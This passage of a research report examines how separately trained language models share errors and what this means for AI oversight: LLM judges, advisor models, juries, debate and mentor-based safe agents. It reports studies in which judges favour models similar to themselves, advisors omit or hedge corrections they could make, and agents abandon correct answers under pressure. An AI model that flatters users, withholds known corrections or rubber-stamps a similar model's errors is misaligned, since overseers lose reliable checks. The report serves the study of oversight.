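Both companies provided their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a small fixed program checks that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions and the rules of logic. The program did not learn from text, so the number of papers that assumed the opposite does not affect its checks. If every textbook stated a false lemma, an advisor trained on those textbooks might accept a proof that relied on it, but Lean would reject the proof because nobody could supply a valid proof of the lemma.

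People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* warns of "vacuous repair", in which a system that cannot prove a claim weakens it until it is trivially true. A proof checker would accept the weakened claim. Szeider therefore checked the statement in OpenAI's Lean version and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis.

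Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof, which provided a further check on the result. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Williams, a prominent sceptic of its stronger form, to study the result.

A proof checker such as Lean would help less with the solvent. It could confirm that a limit of 45 °C follows from the figures for heat output and heat loss, but not that the chemists had measured the heat output correctly. If every paper repeated the same faulty measurement, Lean would still accept a valid derivation of the wrong limit.

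### Which kind of error the hypothesis was

Whether this belief was minority-correct or universally wrong depends on the question. "Is the strong version true?" had a correct minority answer because Williams had said no, so *r* was above zero for a corpus that included those slides. The original hypothesis is less clear. Giving P = NP a 20 percent chance expresses doubt about the hypothesis without calling it false, but nobody can rule out that some obscure page did call it false. No text correctly answered the question "Which algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time?"

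An advisor in 2025 could perhaps have retrieved Williams's opinion if asked who disagreed with the consensus, but it would have had little reason to prefer that opinion to the many unpopular claims that are wrong. Williams defended the opinion partly because doubting the strong version had led to ideas Williams would not otherwise have had, but the algorithm gave everyone else a reason to agree.

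Most universal errors would be harder for a model to correct than this one. Experts called the claim a hypothesis, so a model that described it as "widely believed but unproved" was not wrong. They also knew the question was open, so it was a natural one to give to a model. People are not likely to ask a model to refute a storage limit that every handbook states as fact.

Models often fail even on questions that experts recognize as open. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems, but Fortnow noted in the blog's *Open No More* (2026) that the company's model had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. Still, Gasarch lists two more popular assumptions, besides the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that Anthropic's models refuted that month. One was that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero in substantially fewer than *n*²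 steps. The new algorithm takes about *n*^1.9992. The other concerned shortest paths in networks, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. A fourth assumption that Gasarch favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

Correcting such a belief doesn't automatically correct the conclusions people drew from it. Fortnow points out that the results that depended on the hypothesis may still be true, but have lost their support. The new algorithm also gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A model that learned from the old papers that a faster method was impossible would now have to change its answer to "unknown" for each of those results.

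### Errors that no existing text can expose

A model could not correct some universal errors through any amount of reasoning, because its corpus contains neither the correct answer nor the evidence for it. These errors can occur in the same field as errors that reasoning can expose. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares eight concepts from particle physics, including the neutrino and the Higgs boson. Physicists proposed the neutrino to explain why the electrons from one kind of radioactive decay had a continuous range of energies. A decay into only two particles would have given all the electrons the same energy. A model trained on text from before physicists measured this range would have had no reason to suspect a third particle.

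With the Higgs boson, by contrast, a model that had the theory but no new data could in principle have found the problem, because calculations of certain particle collisions gave impossible probabilities without the boson or something like it. The paper describes the lack of a formal theory in which to prove such theorems as a main limit on automated discovery in physics. That limit may already be shifting, since OpenAI's October 26 announcement also included a result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. But a consistency argument only shows what could be true, and experiments still took decades to find the Higgs boson.

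Errors of this kind are also hard to identify, because a model that fails to find the right answer may just be too weak. Every attempt to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed until October 2026, although the necessary mathematics may have been in print for years.

The solvent's slow reaction with a new tank alloy could be a case where the evidence really is missing. A strong model might list the chemically possible reactions, and better simulations might shorten the list. But if the published data fit both a harmless reaction and a dangerous one, the model cannot tell which one occurs by reasoning longer. Someone would have to leave a piece of the alloy in the solvent for several months and measure what happens.

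## How often separately trained models make the same mistake

If the advisor has learned the same false limit as the agent, it will approve the plan to warm the tank. Two models' mistakes are correlated when both get the same questions wrong more often than independent models would. Researchers have measured this mostly with multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to see whether two wrong answers match.

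### Separating shared mistakes from shared knowledge

How often two models agree is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistake, because accurate models often agree by both being right. Two independent models that each score 90 percent will both be right on 81 percent of questions, even if they never give the same wrong answer.

One remedy is to look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong option. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree one time in three.

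Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses every question and the probability each model gives to every option. It starts with the observed agreement, which is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one according to its probabilities:

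*c*_obs = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option)

It then estimates how often independent models would agree. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *m* is the number of options,

*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(*m* − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct option. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly. The final score is

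CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree.

A positive CAPA score doesn't require a shared misconception. Suppose two models always answer the same half of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose at random on the other half. Each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.625, so *c*_exp is 0.391 + 0.047 = 0.438. They always agree on the first half and agree a quarter of the time on the second, so *c*_obs is 0.625. CAPA is then 0.33 because the same questions are hard for both models, even though they share no false belief.

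### Agreement among hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 on another, run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the corresponding figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

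Accuracy was a better predictor of whether two models would make the same mistake than having the same developer. In a regression on the Helm data, when two models both got a question wrong, they were about 2 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. The predicted rate of agreement was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

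Some models from different companies may not have been trained entirely separately. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models, in which CAPA increased as accuracy did. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers.

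Errors in the answer key could make better models agree more without sharing more false beliefs. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 percent of four-option questions, and two models both give the true answer to all of these. On the rest, they err independently and choose wrong options at random. If each errs on 40 percent of the rest, they give the same answer on 50 percent of the questions marked wrong for both. If each errs on only 10 percent, that figure rises to 89 percent, because most of the questions marked wrong for both are ones with a faulty key. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. This is evidence against difficulty as the main cause of the greater agreement, but it doesn't rule out faulty keys.

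Models also favour some answer letters over others, which can make their wrong answers coincide. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for overall skill, though the result depended on a single small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) corrected for letter preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71 percent), compared with a corrected chance level of 38 percent. The corrected chance levels for the other two Claude models were 31 and 27 percent. All three levels are fairly close to the one in three expected without letter preferences, so these preferences probably explain little of the agreement.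 The samples are tiny, though, and the excess for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Ding also suspected that some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

### How shared errors affect judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent.

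All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on CAPA. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, because a judge can't reward a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

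Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21.

This correlation can be converted into an equivalent number of independent judges. Score each error as 1 and each correct choice as 0, and suppose that every judge's score has variance *v* and every pair of judges has correlation *ρ*. The average score of *n* judges then has variance

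(*v*/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The average of *m* independent judges has variance *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 10 ÷ 2.89 ≈ 3.5

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The ten judges were five open models, each used with two prompts, but judges built on different models can make errors that are even more correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 percent accuracy on a subset of the same comparisons, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

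The effective number measures independence, not accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker open ones, the effective number was 3.8. But the combined vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another, far more than their average correlation would predict.

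### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models had no internet access, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
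| At least one of the 15 is right | 98.4% |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This may overstate the agreement. If the average includes questions that only one model missed, each of those automatically counts as 100 percent agreement. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the level expected by chance is higher than one in three, and would be 67 percent with two failing models.

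The scores in the table imply that the vote was wrong on 48 questions and that at least one model was right on 43 of those. Those 43 are examples of minority-correct beliefs across models, where most models give the same wrong answer and a few give the right one, so the right answer loses the vote.

The 98.4 percent is weak evidence that a minority knew something, because fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7 percent of four-option questions (1 − 0.75^15). Gemini's score is better evidence. It answered 19 more questions correctly than the vote did, so it must have been right on at least 19 of the 48 questions that the vote got wrong, compared with the 12 expected from random guessing.

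The models' answers also can't be used to infer *r*, because *r* is a share of texts. Most texts might state a Colombian rule correctly even if only the strongest models learned it. The 15 models' accuracy ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent, so differences in ability probably explain some of the cases where only one model answered correctly.

None of the five questions that every model missed is a clear case of a universally wrong belief. One asked about a resolution that the prompt did not include. On two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a concrete answer instead. Manrique and colleagues classified one of the remaining two as ambiguous and the other as a matter of contested legal doctrine.

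### When a jury of models helps

Voting across models works better when their wrong answers differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared choosing the most common answer with choosing the answer that had the most support from a jury of four models (Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi), each of which had solved the problem separately. The last column shows how often all four models gave the same wrong answer.

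| Test | Most common of 12 | Jury's choice | Jury unanimously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The largest gain comes from only 30 problems, so 20 percentage points is six problems. The gain on GPQA was not statistically significant.

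These results are compatible with the Colombian ones. Liu compared the jury with repeated answers from one model, whereas Manrique and colleagues compared their vote with the best of 15 models. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. A competition mathematics problem also has many possible wrong answers, while a four-option question has only three.

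Liu calls the rate of unanimous wrong answers the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect them. In its simplest form, the formula for it is

floor = *s*^*M* × P(all *M* models are wrong)

where *s* is the probability that a model that errs gives the one popular wrong answer. For models with average accuracy *a* and error correlation *ρ*,

P(all *M* wrong) = product, for *j* = 0 to *M* − 1, of [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] ÷ (*k* + *j*), with *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

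Suppose four models are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.3^4 = 0.8 percent of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, *k* is 1 and that share rises to 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.767 × 0.825 = 12.3 percent. If *s* is 0.8, the floor is 0.8^4 × 12.3 = 5.0 percent, about fifteen times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Some unanimous errors are not false beliefs. Liu inspected the six of GPQA's 198 questions on which all four models were marked wrong. On two, the models' answers were correct, but the grading program had rejected them because of their format. On another, the models gave an energy per mole when the key gave the same quantity per gram. The other three look more like shared misconceptions or methods. For example, all four models calculated 2,500 revolutions in a particle accelerator instead of 3,536.

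Grading may also have inflated the 14.3 percent on MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes this figure to multiple choice forcing wrong answers to coincide, but four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times. The scores also look low. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the jurors, was right on 63 percent of Ding's GPQA questions, although Ding used a smaller selection and took the majority of ten answers.

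Models can also be combined without voting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained programs to combine several models' forecasts, and the programs beat every individual model on 94 questions about later events. They did this by learning how the models' errors differed, which requires past questions with known answers.

### Why shared errors don't identify their source

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models erred in the same direction on questions about writing systems, and attributed this to their shared web text. Models from different companies also share a basic architecture and similar later training, which could also explain shared errors. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can make mistakes even after training on an error-free corpus, so a shared error need not come from false text.

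The evidence on these other causes is thin. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency of more capable models to make similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training contributes. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training as judges, the correlation between their errors fell slightly. That training used only about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of training by large developers. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues, which included models with the Mamba architecture, suggests that changing the architecture may not reduce shared errors much either.

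The way researchers define an error can also create correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two models that answered "50 percent" to every question would have a correlation of 1 on this measure, because both would be scored against the same outcomes.

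All the multiple-choice studies also depend on answer keys, which record what people believe. As with TruthfulQA, the key probably repeats any universally wrong belief, so models' agreement on it would count as shared knowledge. The studies therefore can't estimate how many universally wrong beliefs models share. They can detect when models give the same answer and it differs from the key, and many of these cases may involve minority-correct beliefs.

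### Sorting shared errors by what the corpus contains

No published study appears to have checked whether the models' training corpus contains corrections of errors that several models share. Jia and colleagues counted supporting and refuting texts for 12 medical claims, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides a framework that links wrong answers to how often rival answers occur in pretraining text. A study of shared errors could build on both.

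A test of whether shared errors come from training text or model design would need models whose training text researchers can search. Any training after pretraining would have to be the same for all the models. Ideally, researchers would train several designs on each of several corpora, since comparing models like talkie and its modern twin changes the text but keeps the design fixed. If models with the same corpus and different designs shared more errors than models with the same design and different corpora, text would be the likelier cause.

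Questions that test for shared mistakes should ask for free-form answers, so that models' preferences for certain answer letters don't affect the results. Experts should remove ambiguous questions before the test. The answer key should include beliefs that were overturned after the training text was collected, or the test would miss the universally wrong beliefs.

For each wrong answer that several models shared, the researchers would search the corpus for texts that answered the question, including paraphrases and translations, and classify the error as minority-correct, apparently universally wrong, or neither. If the search missed a text with the correct answer, a minority-correct belief could look universally wrong. Errors in the third group, such as those on questions that no text answers, would suggest a cause other than copied falsehoods, perhaps a shared tendency to guess the most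 familiar name. With 200 shared errors, the researchers could estimate each group's share to within about 7 percentage points.

Counting texts would still not prove that they caused the errors. The researchers could test this by removing the false passages for a random half of the questions and retraining small models. If the models stopped giving the same wrong answers to those questions but still gave them to the other half, the false passages would have been the cause.

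## What an advisor trained on the same data can catch

An advisor that has learned the solvent's true limit is no help if the agent never consults it. A correction takes four steps:

1. The agent asks the advisor about its plan, or the advisor reviews the plan unasked.
2. The advisor reaches the correct answer.
3. The advisor states that answer clearly.
4. The agent accepts it.

The chance of a correction is the product of the chances of these steps, each measured among the cases where the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the agent asks about 30 percent of the plans that rest on a false belief. The advisor then gives the correct answer 50 percent of the time (steps two and three together), and the agent accepts 80 percent of its correct answers. The share of errors that the advisor corrects is

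0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12 percent

If an advisor trained on the same data reviewed every plan, it would correct 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent. An infallible advisor that waited for questions would correct only 24 percent.

If a belief is universally wrong, an advisor that only recalls text has no chance of succeeding at the second step, so it will never correct the belief, no matter how many plans it reviews.

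### When an agent asks for help

Some theoretical work tries to build the first step into the agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or another system. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works. It considers only the most probable models, just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold β, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them.

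The agent lets the mentor choose the action if even the agent's best plan could earn nothing in one of those models, or if the mentor would earn considerably more under a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor. When the mentor chooses, the fourth step succeeds automatically.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. The probability that it never does so is at least

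1 − (1 − β) ÷ *w*

Here *w* is the agent's initial probability for a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops once the event occurs. If *w* is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the bound is 99 percent. If β is only 0.99, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

The proof works because no observation can rule out that imagined world until the event happens. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering that world and avoids the event, even though nobody has told it the event is bad. Over time, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

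The performance result requires very little of the mentor. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which studies a related design, avoids the word "expert" because its mentor need not be near optimal. Safety requires more of the mentor. The bound covers only actions the agent chooses itself, so Cohen and Hutter can rule out a catastrophe only if the mentor won't cause it. A mentor that trusts the handbooks would warm the tank to 60 °C.

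Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proved a similar guarantee for a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers a large loss, −*L*, possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. The agent is never the first to cause an event if

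*L* ≥ 2^(*K* + *C*)

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and *C* is a constant. An event that takes ten more bits to describe therefore needs an *L* about a thousand times larger. The upper bound on how often the agent hands over for safety grows by the same factor.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor needs to know only a safe action and doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. This can prevent harm even when the mentor holds a universally wrong belief. For example, a mentor that believed 60 °C was safe, but always kept solvents at room temperature, would still protect the tank. However, the agent also avoids harmless and useful actions that its mentors never take. The agent is not computable, so a practical version would have to approximate it.

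Both designs respond to novelty, but a confidently held misconception makes a dangerous action look routine. An agent that has read thousands of handbook pages may assign a probability of only 0.001 to worlds in which 60 °C is dangerous. If β is 0.99 and the probabilities of likelier worlds already add up to that much, the agent ignores the dangerous ones and doesn't ask. Raising β would make the agent consider them, along with many other unlikely dangers. If the agent did ask, an advisor that had read the same pages would confirm the plan.

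The first two steps, the agent asking and the advisor knowing the correct answer, tend to fail together because both are more likely to succeed when the training text contains conflicting answers. Having the advisor review every plan fixes only the first step.

### What can differ when the data are the same

Two copies of one model can reach different answers if their instructions, tasks or tools differ. Giving the advisor a new role can help only if some of the writers it learned from were right. A prompt can do more than assign a role. It can include questions about common errors, about reports that conflict with the handbooks, or about whether anyone has tested the solvent at 60 °C.

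More thinking time can bring out knowledge that a quick answer misses. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a direct question might be "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and a reversed one "Which band played its first gig at that club?"

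Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that models could not recall directly, but few texts dispute these facts. Thinking longer barely helped models with implanted false beliefs, so it probably helps more with facts that models struggle to recall than with errors they are confident about.

Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they chose it from a list. So an advisor that would never suggest 45 °C might still recognize it as correct.

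*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) narrows the checking task further. The system splits several agents' reasoning into steps, finds the point where the agents first disagree, and asks a model which of the next few steps has better support. Across five ways of organizing the agents, this raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points over a majority vote. The researchers trained the checking model on cases where the majority had been wrong, because untrained judges tended to side with the larger group. If every agent copied 60 °C from memory, the system would have no disagreement to examine.

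Calculation tools help when the answer follows from known figures, but they can't show that a published figure is wrong. Access to the agent's activations could reveal an answer that the agent has learned or worked out but doesn't give.

The table shows which errors each difference could help the advisor catch. It splits universally wrong beliefs by whether the corpus contains text that conflicts with the error, facts that imply the right answer, or neither.

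| What the advisor has | Minority-correct | Universally wrong: conflicting text | Universally wrong: derivable answer | Universally wrong: evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different role | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| A prompt about errors, conflicts and tests | Sometimes | Can expose the conflict | Can prompt a derivation | Can show that nobody has run the test |
| More thinking time | Sometimes, less often if the error is firmly held | Sometimes | Yes, within the model's ability | No |
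| A proposed answer to check | Sometimes | Can expose the conflict | Can expose a faulty step | No |
| Calculation tools | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the inputs are right | No |
| The agent's activations | If the agent learned the answer | Perhaps a sign of doubt | If the agent worked it out | No |
| A new measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last column, an advisor helps most by declining to approve the plan. Models can do this when the lack of evidence is obvious. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models real claims and a packet of passages. When the researchers replaced the relevant passages with unrelated ones, the models reached a verdict on only 7 to 14 percent of the claims. Declining would be harder in the solvent case, because the handbooks seem to answer the question.

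### Whether the advisor says so

A model can recognize a false statement and still help someone who relies on it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages on false statements from academic subjects. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student wanted search terms related to the statement, or a professor wanted papers about it.

The models challenged the false statement in 65.3 percent of their replies to the students and professors. Most models challenged it less often than when asked about it directly. In some cases they didn't know the statement was false, but the drop shows that models also leave out corrections they could make.

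Models also challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend. An advisor may therefore be less likely to challenge the agent's claim about the solvent, since the agent would probably cite a handbook.

When the models did object, they often hedged. Across all replies to the students and professors, 29.4 percent mixed an objection with praise or agreement. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any objection. The researchers then showed replies to 300 people. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 28.7 percent of the time after an indirect objection, and 46.7 percent of the time after an explicit one. An AI agent won't skip lines as a person might, but it could still treat a hedged objection as minor.

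An operator could avoid some of this by having the advisor answer a direct question, such as "Is this solvent stable at 60 °C?", before it does anything else with the plan. As a simpler remedy, the researchers tried starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute". Some models then challenged false statements in English as often as when asked directly, but they also challenged more true statements.

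### Whether the agent accepts

A good agent accepts right corrections and rejects wrong ones. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured both in ten models. Each model answered four-option questions, and a user then suggested a wrong option if the model was right, or the right option if it was wrong.

The table shows six of the models. Its last column applies the measured rates to an advisor that always disagrees with the agent. This advisor proposes the right answer when the agent is wrong and a wrong answer when the agent is right. For GPT-4o, it would correct 16.7 × 0.799 = 13.3 percent of all answers and change 83.3 × 0.083 = 6.9 percent from right to wrong.

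| Model | Right at first | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a correction | Effect of constant disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.7% | 9.9% | 43.4% | +7.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | +6.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | −1.7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | −12.2 points |
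| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | −37.0 points |

Constant disagreement would help only three of the ten models. SmolLM3-3B accepted every correction only because it adopted whatever option the user proposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely gave up a right answer, but it was right so often at first that even a few losses outweighed the corrections it accepted.

These models are small or fairly old, and the suggestions came without reasons. Models should be more selective about which suggestions they accept when the suggestions come with evidence. But many of the models' mistakes were probably weakly held guesses. Models with implanted beliefs mostly kept them in debate, so these figures may greatly understate how often an agent would reject a correction to a firm misconception.

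### Critique and debate between equals

If the agent and the advisor have learned the same things, an exchange of opinions may not help on average. *Debate or Vote* (2025) explains this with a model in which each agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose an agent's tally is 2 for 45 °C and 8 for 60 °C, so it gives the true limit a probability of 0.2. It reads one answer from another agent with the same belief and adds it to the tally. There is a 20 percent chance that the answer is 45 °C, which raises the probability to 3/11, and an 80 percent chance that it is 60 °C, which lowers it to 2/11. The expected probability is

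0.2 × 3/11 + 0.8 × 2/11 = 0.2

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. On this account, most of the benefit usually credited to debate comes from majority voting.

The average can rise if correct answers carry more weight. If the agent counted each answer of 45 °C twice, the expected probability would be 0.2 × 4/12 + 0.8 × 2/11 = 0.212. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that this can happen when agents state their confidence and the more confident ones are more often right. It also recommends starting with varied answers to make the right one more likely to be among them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models to criticize what they read. If their criticism tends to favour the truth, it adds evidence beyond the answers.

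*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the tally model with a more optimistic theory, in which one response that strongly fits the truth makes the next round more accurate. Some agent still has to supply that response. When a belief is universally wrong, the tally for the true limit starts at zero and reading other agents' answers never adds to it, so the true limit would have to come from criticism or calculation.

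The results of debate on ordinary questions vary with the model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, while debate among copies of Qwen3-4B, under the same rules, gained in every round.

Debate can also inform a third party. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. It did not improve when a single copy argued for one assigned answer.

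Weaker AI judges mostly gained nothing. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant. When several copies of one model discussed the debate as a panel, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right were more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

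The researchers ensured that one debater would defend the truth. Nobody can do this for the solvent's exact limit without already knowing that limit, but an operator could assign one copy to argue that 60 °C is unsafe, whatever it believes. However, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuade best when they defend what they believe, so if the copies shared a misconception, the one defending it would be more convincing.

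*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides stronger evidence for critique. One copy of a model solved a programming or logic problem, another copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge did better when it heard from both copies than when it heard only from the one that wrote the solution. It approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones.

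The critic had the same knowledge as the copy that made the mistake, so these results support having a second copy check the first one's work. But the results depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on the judge checking the criticism instead of just summarizing it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own after receiving criticism.

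Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The study also used tasks where a critic could find a counterexample by reasoning, which isn't always possible with a storage limit. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, recommends testing both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task.

### The cost of false alarms

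Most minority claims are wrong, so an advisor trained to disagree will raise many false alarms. Pavlíček and colleagues measured the effect of letting a second procedure overrule a single model's verdict. In that procedure, two roles quote evidence for and against a claim, and an auditor assesses each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support. If the procedure reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the model's.

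Adding an auditor raised the most accurate single model's score from 186 to 195 correct verdicts on 300 claims. Across the models tested, auditing also overturned four or five in every hundred correct verdicts. At that rate, it would have made about eight of the 186 correct verdicts wrong and corrected about 17 wrong ones. Asking the single model five times and taking a vote gave 196 correct verdicts at a similar cost. An auditor from a different model family was no more independent of the first model than one from the same family.

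How much false alarms matter depends on what happens when the advisor objects. If the advisor's answer replaces the agent's, objections help only if the answers they correct outweigh the ones they spoil. If an objection only triggers a test, the advisor can be wrong far more often and still be useful. Suppose a test costs $2,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss if the objection were right. The test is worth running if the objection has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being right. But tests take time, and an agent that waits for hundreds of them may be of little use.

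Frequent false alarms could also weaken the fourth step. Suppose training the advisor to object raises the share of false beliefs it catches from 50 to 70 percent, but the agent learns to accept only 40 percent of the advisor's objections instead of 80. The advisor would then correct 28 percent of false beliefs (0.7 × 0.4), down from 40 percent (0.5 × 0.8).

### How much identical data matters

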